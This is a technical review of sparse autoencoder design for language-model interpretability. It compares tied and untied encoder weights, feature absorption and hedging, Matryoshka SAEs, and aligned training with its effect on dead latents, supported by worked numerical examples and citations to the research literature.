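In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the early studies of SAEs on language models, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tied the weights. Their code is z = ReLU(Mx + b) and their reconstruction is x̂ = Mᵀz, where every row of M has length one. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as the direction that defines it, or very similar. They also wanted to halve memory use and avoid deciding which of two vectors is the learned feature.

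Tying saves a lot of memory when the dictionary is wide. Bricken and colleagues estimate that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, on a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. Tying would remove about half of them, or allow about twice as many latents for the same number of parameters. A fair comparison at equal parameter count should therefore give the tied SAE the wider dictionary.

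Researchers who leave the weights untied disagree about what counts as the feature. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) take the decoder vector as what a latent represents and the code entry as how much of it is present. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat the pair as the feature, because the encoder vector determines when the latent fires and the decoder vector determines the effect of its firing.

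Layers read their input through dot products, but this doesn't imply that an SAE should have tied weights and read each feature by a dot product with that feature's direction. A neuron's input weights can subtract one direction from another as easily as they can copy one. The vector (1, −0.75) from the earlier example reads its feature by a dot product, although it is not the feature's direction.

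### Orthogonal and overlapping features

If each feature i is present at strength sᵢ and every direction dᵢ has length one, a tied encoder with no bias reads feature j as

dⱼ·x = sⱼ + Σ sᵢ(dᵢ·dⱼ), summed over all i other than j

If the directions are orthogonal, the sum is zero and the reading is exact. Otherwise, the sum is the leakage from the other features.

Take d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.8. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The tied encoder correctly outputs 1 for feature 1, but it also outputs 0.8 for feature 2. The reconstruction is (1, 0) + 0.8·(0.8, 0.6) = (1.64, 0.48), with a squared error of 0.64.

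The encoder vectors (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) avoid this. The first has a dot product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂, and the second has 0 with d₁ and 1 with d₂. Each has length 5/3 and is 53 degrees away from its own decoder vector (a cosine of 0.6).

The extra length amplifies noise. Real activations contain more than two features, and the small contributions of all the others may act roughly like isotropic noise, meaning random variation of the same size σ in every direction. That noise adds an error of typical size σ to a reading by a unit vector, and 5σ/3 to a reading by the longer vectors. For feature 1, the mean squared error is:

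tied: 0.64 × (mean of s₂²) + σ²

untied: (25/9)σ²

If feature 2 is present on 1% of inputs, always at strength 1, the tied reading has the smaller error once σ exceeds 0.06. So when features are rare, a little noise is enough to make the plain dot product more accurate on average than the other reading, even though it is badly wrong whenever feature 2 appears.

More generally, if two features have cosine c, the encoder vectors that avoid interference have length 1/√(1 − c²) and a cosine of √(1 − c²) with their decoder vectors.

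| Cosine between the features | Leakage when tied | Length of the interference-free encoder vector | Its cosine with the decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 3.20 | 0.31 |

Tying therefore costs little for a pair of nearly orthogonal features and a great deal for close neighbours.

Tying can also distort the dictionary, because each vector must both detect a feature and reconstruct it. Suppose every activation is either d₁ or d₂, equally often and always at strength 1, and the SAE has no decoder bias, as in the formula of Cunningham and colleagues. A tied SAE with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs both activations exactly, coding d₂ as 0.8 and 0.6. A tied ReLU SAE with the true directions cannot reconstruct both exactly. Its best reconstruction uses a bias of −0.4 on both latents, which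 leaves a squared error of 0.064 and both latents active on every input. The orthogonal pair has a higher average sparsity penalty, 1.2λ compared with λ, but a lower total loss whenever λ is below 0.32. Training would then favour the direction (0, 1), which is not a feature. In an untied SAE, the true directions reconstruct both activations exactly with a penalty of λ.

### What a bias or threshold can repair

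Latent 2 needs a bias of −0.8 to stay at zero when feature 1 has strength 1, but this bias also reduces a correct activation of 1 to 0.2.

A JumpReLU avoids this reduction. With a threshold of 0.9, latent 2 outputs zero for the leak of 0.8 and passes a true reading of 1 in full. But this works only if the strengths don't vary too much. If feature 1 has strength 2, latent 2 reads 1.6, more than the 1 it reads when feature 2 is present at strength 1. If two features occur one at a time and over the same range of strengths, a threshold can separate them only if the strongest occurrence is less than 1/c times as strong as the weakest. This limit is 1.25 times at a cosine of 0.8 and 10 times at a cosine of 0.1.

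TopK handles varying strengths better because it compares the latents with each other. If k = 1 and only feature 1 is present, d₁ gives the largest reading at any strength, and that reading is correct. With k = 2, the leak remains unless other latents have larger readings.

Neither thresholding nor TopK gives the right strengths when both features are present. If both have strength 1, the activation is (1.8, 0.6) and each tied latent has a value of 1.8. A threshold of 0.9 keeps both values, so the reconstruction is 1.8 times as long as the activation. TopK with k = 1 discards one of the two features. The untied encoder vectors correctly give 1 for each feature.

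### Tying and untying in 2023

Cunningham and colleagues studied two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, focusing mainly on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They used automated interpretability scores to compare their latents with single coordinates, random directions, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. The latents scored far higher than these alternatives in early layers, but by layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they showed little improvement.

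None of these baselines was an untied SAE, so the results show that tied SAEs can find interpretable directions but not that tying helped. On that question, Cunningham and colleagues report only that tying did not reduce performance on the residual stream but sometimes reduced it on the activations of MLP layers, the network's layers of neurons.

Their tied SAEs could still separate related contexts. One latent fired on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the network's prediction of a following "s". Two other latents fired on apostrophes in different contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't".

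A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published SAEs with untied weights, trained on MLP activations. Three of their latents responded to different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their decoder vectors pointed in similar directions. Their encoder vectors did too, but were further apart, which Bricken and colleagues say reduces crosstalk between the three latents. They see the encoder as an approximation to a multi-step search for the best sparse code that uses less compute than the search itself, and argue that untying the weights gives the encoder more capacity.

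The tilt is in the direction the two-feature example predicts, but it seems smaller. In that example, the decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.8 and the interference-free encoder vectors a cosine of −0.8. With three features whose decoder vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.8, the interference-free encoder vectors have pairwise cosines of −0.44. The base64 encoder vectors still pointed in similar directions, so they had probably removed only part of the interference. The thresholds may have dealt with some of the rest, or the longer encoder vectors needed to remove it might have let in too much noise.

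This case also makes redundancy harder to measure. Zhang and Wang count latents with near-identical decoder vectors as redundant. This is usually right in a tied SAE, where such latents also have near-identical encoder vectors. In an untied SAE, they can have different encoder vectors and fire on different inputs, as the base64 latents do.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously test each design choice separately, and offer intuition and anecdotal evidence instead. The base64 latents show how one untied encoder dealt with interference, but they did not train a tied SAE on the same activations for comparison.

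The two groups' findings are compatible, because tying seemed harmful only on MLP activations. One possible reason is that Bricken and colleagues collected their activations after a ReLU, where no entry is negative. Vectors without negative entries cannot have a negative dot product, so the features may overlap and leak more. Neither group tested this explanation.

### How far apart the vectors are

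Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated Bricken and colleagues' work using another one-layer language model. In a comment published with their paper, he reports a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, an angle of 60 degrees. He takes this as evidence that the two vectors serve different purposes and should not be tied.

More recent SAEs also have distinct encoder and decoder vectors. Liu and Deng measured the cosine between each latent's two vectors in two public collections, Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma-2-9B and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma Scope, the mean cosine is about 0.8 (37 degrees) in most layers but falls to about 0.55 in early layers. For Llama Scope, it is substantially lower at every depth. Llama Scope's SAEs have twice as many latents (32,768 against 16,384), so the difference may come from the SAEs rather than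 the networks.

By the two-feature formula, a latent that avoids interference from a single neighbour has an encoder-decoder cosine of 0.8 if its cosine with that neighbour is 0.6, and an encoder-decoder cosine of 0.5 if its cosine with the neighbour is 0.87. Real latents have many neighbours, so they can have the measured encoder-decoder cosines without any single neighbour being that close.

### Does the difference justify untying?

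The measured cosines show that the encoder and decoder vectors diverge when training can adjust them separately, but not that the resulting features are truer. Training adjusts every free weight to reduce reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, and exactly equal vectors are a very special case, so an untied SAE would probably move away from them whether or not the features improved.

Some of the difference between the encoder and decoder vectors may have no function. Suppose the third entry of every activation is zero. The encoder vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) then give identical readings, but their cosines with the decoder vector (1, 0, 0) are 1 and 0.71. More generally, an encoder vector can have components along directions in which the activations hardly vary, and these can lower the cosine with almost no effect on the code.

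Letting the encoder differ from the decoder can also produce latents that nobody can interpret. In Nanda's replication, more than half of the latents fired extremely rarely, and these had almost the same encoder vector but different decoder vectors. On one input, 95% of them fired at once. Tied weights would prevent this, because latents with the same encoder vector would also have the same decoder vector. Many latents that read the same direction but write different ones are not a useful set of features. Nanda could not interpret the shared direction, but he found it again with a different random seed, so it may reflect something real in the network.

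Bricken and colleagues also found a group of very rare latents, almost none of them interpretable. They could distinguish these from the other latents using firing frequency, bias and the dot product of the encoder and decoder vectors. *Aligned Training* likewise finds that low alignment scores tend to go with poor features, though the correlation between alignment and automated interpretability is only 0.32.

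Unlike the cosine, the alignment score depends on the length of the encoder vector. The encoder vector (1, −4/3) has a cosine of 0.6 with d₁ but an alignment score of 1. If its length were 1 instead of 5/3, the cosine would be the same, but the alignment score would fall to 0.6 and the SAE would reconstruct only 60% of the feature. Cosines alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a latent that corrects for interference from one that measures its own feature poorly.

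Letting the encoder differ from the decoder's transpose may be harmful even for a latent with a good alignment score. The subtraction that removes interference can also prevent a general latent from firing whenever a more specific one fires, which is called feature absorption.

Liu and Deng offer some evidence that encoder and decoder vectors carry different information. They compared encoder vectors with the network's input-token embeddings, and decoder vectors with the directions it uses to predict output tokens. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder vectors matched coherent groups of input tokens, while almost no decoder vectors matched groups of output tokens. The pattern reversed in late layers.

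However, Llama uses different vectors for input and output tokens, so some of the split could appear even if every latent's encoder and decoder vectors were identical. Gemma 2 is a cleaner test because it uses the same vectors for both. In Gemma 2, the two comparisons gave similar patterns across the layers, with more matches near the beginning and end of the network than in the middle. That is weak evidence for separate roles, although similar totals could still hide differences between individual latents.

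A direct test would be to train tied and untied SAEs on the same activations, with equal L0 and parameter counts, and check which features better predict the effects of interventions on the network. Toy data with known directions would also help if it included overlapping features, varying strengths and noise, because the best encoder in the worked example depends on all three. For now, the interference calculation is a better argument for untying than the measured cosines are.

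### Present uses

Some researchers still tie the weights. Shin and Kim (2026) do so in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, where they train TopK SAEs on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole sentences for search. They say that tying stabilises training and makes features more coherent, but they report no comparison with untied SAEs. Their largest SAE has 12,288 latents, 32 of them active on each input. It captures 92.6% of the variance, and 0.74% of its latents are dead.

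The average absolute cosine between two of its decoder vectors is 0.04, not far above the 0.025 expected for random directions in 1,024 dimensions. This suggests that most pairs leak little into each other. But the average can hide close neighbours, where tying does the most harm. If every latent had ten neighbours at a cosine of 0.8, those neighbours would add less than 0.001 to the average.

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used separate encoder and decoder matrices for a similar task. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts and had no dead latents at the end of training. Tying is therefore not necessary to avoid dead latents on this kind of data. Both studies also used an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, so the low share of dead latents in Shin and Kim's SAEs is not good evidence that tying stabilises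 training.

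## Missing and merged features: absorption and hedging

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named feature absorption, one of the risks of untied weights. It arises when a specific feature (the child) occurs only with a more general one (the parent), as "pig" implies "mammal". The child's latent comes to include the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stops firing when the child is present. Feature hedging is a related failure in which correlated features mix into one latent because the dictionary is too narrow to represent them separately. Tying the weights helps against absorption but not hedging.

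### How absorption lowers the penalty

Let p and c be orthogonal directions of length one, for a parent and a child. The activation is p when only the parent is present and p + c when both are. Two latents can rebuild both activations exactly in either of these ways:

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Code for p | Code for p + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, separate | p | p | 1 | 1 |
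| Child, separate | c | c | 0 | 1 |
| Parent, absorbing | p − c | p | 1 | 0 |
| Child, absorbing | √2 c | (p + c)/√2 | 0 | √2 |

With separate latents, the L1 penalty on p + c is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. In the absorbing pair, the parent's encoder vector subtracts c, so the parent's latent has activation 1 − 1 = 0 on p + c. The child's latent reconstructs both features, since its activation √2 times its decoder vector (p + c)/√2 is p + c. The penalty falls to √2λ, about 1.41λ, and one latent is active instead of two. The penalty on p alone is λ in both cases, so nothing in the training loss favours the separate latents.

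Training can reach the absorbing pair gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider the encoder vectors p − δc and c with the decoder vectors p and c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (separate) to 1 (absorbing). The reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the penalty on p + c is 2 − δ. In their proof, the child's decoder vector can grow longer as δ increases, so the penalty falls to 1. If the decoder vectors are kept at length one, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1.

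The alignment score does not detect absorption, because both absorbing latents score exactly 1: (p − c)·p = 1 and √2 c·(p + c)/√2 = 1.

### What tying prevents

With tied weights, a latent whose decoder direction is p must also have p as its encoder direction. The dot product of p with both p and p + c is 1, so no bias or threshold can turn the latent off on p + c without also turning it off on p.

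However, tying does not guarantee the true features. The tied vectors (p + c)/√2 and (p − c)/√2 also reconstruct both p and p + c exactly. On p, both latents are active at 0.71, and on p + c, only the first is active, at 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41 in both cases. The true features would give a penalty of 1 on p and 2 on p + c. Ignoring shrinkage, the wrong pair therefore has the lower average penalty if more than 41% of the parent's occurrences include the child.

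The argument also depends on each latent firing independently of the others. In a TopK SAE with k = 1, take the tied vectors p and (p + c)/√2. Their readings on p are 1 and 0.71, so only the first latent fires. On p + c they are 1 and 1.41, so only the second fires and the parent's latent does not. Both reconstructions are exact, so this is absorption with tied weights. The outcome is less clear-cut with a larger k, but tying protects less against absorption when latents compete.

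### Toy experiments

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on artificial activations containing four orthogonal features of strength 1 in 50 dimensions. The first feature occurred in 25% of activations and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only with the first, still in 5% of activations, the SAE learned the absorbing pair. The other two features were unaffected.

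An absorbing latent writes the parent and the child in a fixed ratio, which is a problem if their strengths vary. When the parent's strength varied slightly, the parent's latent became active again as a correction. When both features had strength 1, the child's latent had a value of 1.27 and the parent's 0.22. At a parent strength of 0.9, the parent's latent fell to 0.12, and at 0.75 it was inactive. The child's latent was therefore supplying about 0.78 of the parent, and the parent's latent represented only the excess. Under this partial absorption, as Chanin and colleagues call it, the parent's latent greatly understates the parent's strength when the child is present.

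Absorption can occur even when the child feature sometimes appears without the parent. With 5% of the child's occurrences lacking the parent, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. A stronger sparsity penalty made absorption worse. In one setting where the child sometimes appeared alone, raising the penalty coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 stopped the parent's latent from firing at all when both features were present. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty, because using one latent for two features allows another latent to fire, which improves the reconstruction.

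When the same researchers tied the weights in the four-feature setting, the SAE recovered the true directions in both its encoder and decoder. They then put ten features into nine dimensions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude between every pair. Untied SAEs still absorbed the parent, and tied SAEs still recovered every direction, but their reconstruction error no longer reached zero. Some error is expected because tied latents interfere with one another when features overlap. In both settings, the child was active in 20% of the cases where the parent was, well below the 41% at which the wrong tied pair has a lower loss than the correct one.

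### The latent that misses "short"

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a feature whose presence they could check, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave the small model Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. They trained a linear classifier (a probe) for each letter on the activations at the new word's position, then looked in the Gemma Scope SAEs for the latent whose encoder vector was closest to each probe.

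The latents did worse than the probes in every SAE. Latents in sparse SAEs tended to be right when they fired but missed many cases, while those in denser SAEs caught more cases but also fired wrongly.

One latent at layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Another latent, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

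Deleting the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder vector and repeated the deletion, it had no significant effect. The model was evidently using the part of the latent that pointed along "starts with S", as the derivation predicts for an absorbed parent.

The small cosine is less surprising if the child is much stronger than the parent. Suppose the activation is p + 5c. The sparsity penalty is 6 with separate latents and √26, about 5.10, with one absorbing latent, so absorption removes almost all of the parent's contribution to the penalty. The absorbing decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.20 with p. An encoder vector of p − 0.2c is enough to make the parent latent zero on this activation, and it has a cosine of 0.98 with the parent's decoder vector, p. A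 parent latent can therefore fail to activate when the child is present even though its encoder and decoder vectors are almost identical.

Tying also protects less well when the child feature is strong. At a strength of 5, the wrong tied directions have a lower loss than the correct ones once the child accompanies the parent more than 16% of the time. "Short" makes up far less than 16% of words beginning with S, so by this calculation a tied SAE should still keep the two features apart.

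### Absorption rates

*A is for Absorption* measures absorption by first identifying the main latents for a letter. There may be several, because a feature can split harmlessly, for example into one latent for "L" and one for "l". Chanin and colleagues add a latent to the set if it raises the F1 score of a classifier on the set by more than 0.03. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents. A word counts as absorbed if one latent affects the model's answer much more than any other (by at least 1.0 in their logit measure) and has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

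Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates. They consider their measure an underestimate, since it ignores latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another position.

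Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, replaced the deletion test with a calculation that works at any layer and counts partial absorption. For each word it adds up how much the SAE's latents contribute along the probe's direction:

absorption score = absorbing latents' contribution / (absorbing latents' + main latents' contribution)

If the main latent contributes 0.25 and other latents 0.75, the score is 0.75. The benchmark averages this score over all words the probe classifies correctly. This measure improves coverage, but a contribution along the probe's direction is weaker evidence than a change in the model's answer.

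Among seven SAE designs, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries, had the least. Absorption grew with dictionary size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It fell as L0 rose. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports SAEBench absorption scores of 36% and 33% for SAEs at two layers of Gemma-2-2B, each with a spread of about 20 points. Those SAEs explained only about 17% of the variance, so they may not be typical.

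Most of this evidence concerns spelling, where the correct answer is easy to check. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts in GPT-2. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* leaves the absorption measure out of its audit on the grounds that it diagnoses a single kind of failure, so it remains unclear how noisy the measure is.

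None of these comparisons includes a tied SAE. Karvonen and colleagues initialize the encoder and decoder matrices as transposes of each other, which reduces dead latents, but then let the two matrices diverge during training. There seems to be no published test of whether tying reduces absorption in a language model, so the claim that it does rests on the derivation and the toy experiments.

### Hedging

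The toy SAEs had as many latents as features. Language models probably have far more features than any SAE has latents. In that case, tied weights can fail in a different way.

Suppose a tied SAE has a single latent, with no bias, for the parent and child above. The parent occurs alone in 30% of activations and with the child in 10%. Let the latent's vector have length one and lie at an angle θ from p towards c. Its squared error is sin²θ on p and 1 − sin 2θ on p + c, so the average error is

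0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

At θ = 0, the latent is exactly the parent, and the error is 0.1. The error is lowest at θ = 17°, where it is 0.07, because mixing in some of the child makes the reconstruction of p slightly worse but that of p + c much better. If the two percentages are swapped, the best angle is 40°, close to the 45° of p + c. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, plot the loss for these two cases and find the same pattern. A sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing, because the child never occurs without the parent, so including it does not make the latent fire more often.

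Hedging comes from squared error rather than from the pressure for sparsity that causes absorption. It requires only that features be correlated, not that they form a strict hierarchy. Hedging mixes features in both the encoder and the decoder, so requiring the two to be equal does not prevent it.

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on two orthogonal features and varied the correlation between them. When the features were independent, the latent represented only the first feature, although the decoder bias included the second at its average strength. When the second feature was more common in the presence of the first, the latent mixed it in under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. When the second feature was less common in the presence of the first, the latent included it with a negative sign, and a stronger penalty did not change this. SAEs with two latents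 recovered both features in both correlated cases.

To measure hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and an unextended copy. If an old latent's decoder vector contained a component of a missing feature, it should lose that component once the feature has its own latent. They took the difference between the old latents' decoder vectors in the two SAEs, projected it onto the new latents, and subtracted its projection onto random directions. They used decoder vectors because absorption by a new, more specific latent would change only the parent's encoder vector. A new latent for a more general feature might also change its children's decoder vectors, so the measure may not isolate hedging perfectly.

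On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones. It declined with width but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. In one case, a new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used for such links. This fits the pattern of a parent latent that had included part of a missing child feature's direction.

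### Trading one failure for the other

A narrower dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off. Their first few latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If a general latent in the first group does not activate on "short", later latents cannot compensate in that group's reconstruction, so absorption increases its error. But the first group is in effect a very narrow SAE, so it hedges.

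Chanin and colleagues propose weighting the loss of each group. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder vector and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight might cancel the two effects. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, giving the inner group a weight of 0.25 produced almost perfect features. When the children instead accompanied the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left some absorption of the rarest child and some hedging of the most common.

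They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents in five nested groups on Gemma-2-2B, using ten random seeds for each setting. Weighting each group about 0.75 times as much as the next larger group gave better results than either an ordinary or a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether deleting latents damages only the intended classifier. Absorption remained low. The probe perturbation result is weak evidence, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that this score can fall as an SAE trains. The same paper found that single-latent sparse probing is poor at distinguishing similar Matryoshka SAEs, though using ten seeds helps.

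### The dispute over sparsity

Supporters of untied weights can reasonably reply that most features in untied SAEs are still interpretable and useful, and that tying the weights would make the codes much denser on real activations. Karvonen and colleagues find that sparser SAEs are often easier for people to interpret. A few gaps in a "starts with S" latent may be acceptable in exchange for a code that someone can read.

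Critics answer that sparsity is only a proxy for the real aim of finding the features the network uses. Some of those features are probably common, such as whether a word is a noun, and a latent that accurately tracks one would have to fire often. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE, which could reconstruct every activation with a single active latent and reveal nothing about the network's representations.

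Some of the evidence that untied latents are interpretable also comes from tests that rarely detect absorption. The automated score in SAEBench uses four passages on which a latent fires and ten random ones. If a "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", this lowers its score only when "short" appears in one of the random passages. In the same benchmark, wider dictionaries generally had better interpretability scores and worse absorption.

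The disagreement is partly about what the features are. Suppose that, instead of a parent and child, the network has two overlapping features that never occur together, with directions p and (p + c)/√2. The encoder vectors that remove interference between them are p − c and √2 c. These are also the encoder vectors of the absorbing pair, which would be the correct answer in this case. If the strengths never vary, the two accounts predict identical activations, and we cannot tell them apart from the SAE or its training data. The offset encoder vectors of Bricken and colleagues' three base64 latents may remove interference, or they may partly hide a general base64 feature that all three share.

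Two kinds of evidence could distinguish these accounts. If p and c vary in strength independently, they are probably separate features. The same is true if the network's later layers use p by itself, as Gemma-2-2B seems to do when it spells "short". The spelling experiment is the best reason to regard the gap in the "starts with S" latent as an error.

Synthetic data avoids the ambiguity because the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a model with 16,384 features, many in hierarchies where a child can occur only with its parent. SAEs trained on it can reconstruct activations well while their latents match the true features poorly, much as in language models. This model would be a good place to test tied weights because its features overlap, vary in strength and outnumber the latents. The first toy experiments on tying had at most one of those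 complications.

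## Partial ties between encoder and decoder

Tied weights make each encoder vector equal to its decoder vector, and free weights let the two differ in any way. In between, the two can start equal and then train separately, the loss can penalise long weight vectors or a large difference between encoder and decoder, or a formula can fix their dot product. Researchers have tried these partial ties mainly to reduce the number of latents that never fire, called dead latents, and how much the dictionary changes with the random seed.

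### Equal weights at the start

A dead latent has no effect on the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss gives it no gradient and ordinary training cannot revive it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without precautions. They mainly used two methods to prevent this. Tied initialisation starts each encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector, then leaves both free to change during training. AuxK is an extra loss that trains latents that have not fired for about 10 million tokens to reconstruct the error left by the others. It increases training compute by about 10%. With both methods, 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead. Tied initialisation also substantially reduced the reconstruction error.

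A simple calculation suggests why the starting direction matters. Suppose the activations are Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, and one latent with no bias makes the whole reconstruction. Its encoder vector is w and its decoder vector d has length one. On average, adding this latent changes the squared error by

σ² (½‖w‖² − w·d)

If w = d, the error falls by σ²/2. If w is a random unit vector unrelated to d, w·d is close to zero in a space of several hundred dimensions, and the error rises by about σ²/2. Training can undo this increase by turning the two vectors towards each other or by making the latent fire less, but the second can result in a dead latent.

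Latents that die early also stay close to their tied initialisation. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, used this initialisation for TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small. After training, a cluster of latents still had an encoder-decoder cosine of about 0.9, and these were almost exactly the latents whose activation never rose above 3. They were often hard to interpret, and almost none resembled a latent in another public SAE for the same network. So in an SAE that started tied, a cosine near 1 may only mean that the latent has hardly trained.

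### The alignment score

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung fix the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors throughout training. They start from the distribution of this dot product, the alignment score w·d, in ordinary SAEs. In public SAEs for Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the distribution has two peaks, with many latents scoring close to 1 and a substantial fraction close to 0. Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that latents scoring near or below zero are artefacts of training.

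They offer two correlations as evidence. For an SAE trained on MLP activations from Pythia, the alignment score had a correlation of 0.65 with rediscovery, measured as the cosine between a latent and its closest match in a second, larger SAE. Its correlation with automated interpretability, mentioned earlier, was 0.32. In a linear fit, the alignment score would account for 42% of the variance in rediscovery but only 10% of the variance in interpretability. The alignment score is still a useful first check because it can be computed from the weights alone, while measuring rediscovery requires a second SAE.

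Rediscovery across SAEs is also an imperfect standard. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that latents shared by more SAEs were easier to interpret on average, but that many latents found in only one SAE also scored well on interpretability.

An encoder vector and a decoder vector can have a good alignment score while pointing in different directions. Zhang and Wang measured median encoder-decoder angles of 24 to 50 degrees across families of SAEs, and call the mismatch natural and necessary. With a decoder vector of length 1, the score is 1 at 24 degrees if the encoder vector has length 1.09, and at 50 degrees if it has length 1.56. They attribute the mismatch to activations clustering around a common mean, which means an encoder vector has to be nearly perpendicular to that mean to stay inactive on most inputs. But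 in their measurements the decoder vectors were about as close to perpendicular to the mean, so this explains little of the angle between the two.

### How aligned training works

Aligned training makes every alignment score exactly 1. Each latent has a decoder vector d and a second trainable vector a, which can take any value. The SAE computes the encoder vector from them:

w = a + ((1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²) d

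This moves a along the direction of d until its dot product with d is 1. The vectors whose dot product with d is 1 form a hyperplane perpendicular to d, and w is the point on it closest to a. For example, if d = (0.8, 0.6) and a = (0, 1), their dot product is 0.6, so w = (0, 1) + 0.4·(0.8, 0.6) = (0.32, 1.24), and w·d = 0.256 + 0.744 = 1.

The same formula can be written as

w = d/‖d‖² + (the part of a perpendicular to d)

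If d has length one and the perpendicular part is zero, then w = d, which is the tied SAE of Cunningham and colleagues. Aligned training lets the perpendicular part vary freely, so the decoder vector (1, 0) can have the encoder vector (1, −4/3), which removed the interference from (0.8, 0.6) in the earlier example. Tying rules out this encoder vector. On a layer with 768 entries, such as those of Pythia 160M, tying removes all 768 free numbers from each encoder vector, while aligned training removes one.

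### Reconstruction and dead latents

Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M and one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens. For ReLU SAEs, aligned training gave better reconstructions than standard training in both networks, at all three SAE sizes and all four strengths of the sparsity penalty. Aligned training also helped TopK and BatchTopK SAEs over part of the range. They plot these gains but do not tabulate them.

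About 20% of latents were dead in the standard ReLU SAEs with 4,000 latents, while almost none were dead in the aligned ones. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which is easy to lower by silencing a latent. This cannot fully explain the difference, because aligned training also reduced dead latents in TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. Some of the benefit may come from the start of training, since an aligned latent has a score of 1 from the first step. Brzozowski and Chung do not say whether their standard SAEs began with tied weights, so the main experiments cannot separate the effect of the lasting constraint from that of a better start.

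In a longer run on Gemma, with 500 million tokens and 65,000 latents, aligned training still gave better reconstruction than both the standard SAEs and the published SAEBench checkpoints. SAEBench uses tied initialisation by default, so tied initialisation alone probably does not explain the difference.

Aligned training can also be combined with p-annealing, which starts with an L1 penalty and changes it during training so that it comes closer to counting active latents. On Pythia, p-annealing alone left about 27% of latents dead, and adding alignment brought this close to zero. Reconstruction also mostly improved, although p-annealing alone recovered slightly more loss at the sparsest settings.

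### Dead latents from an off-centre start

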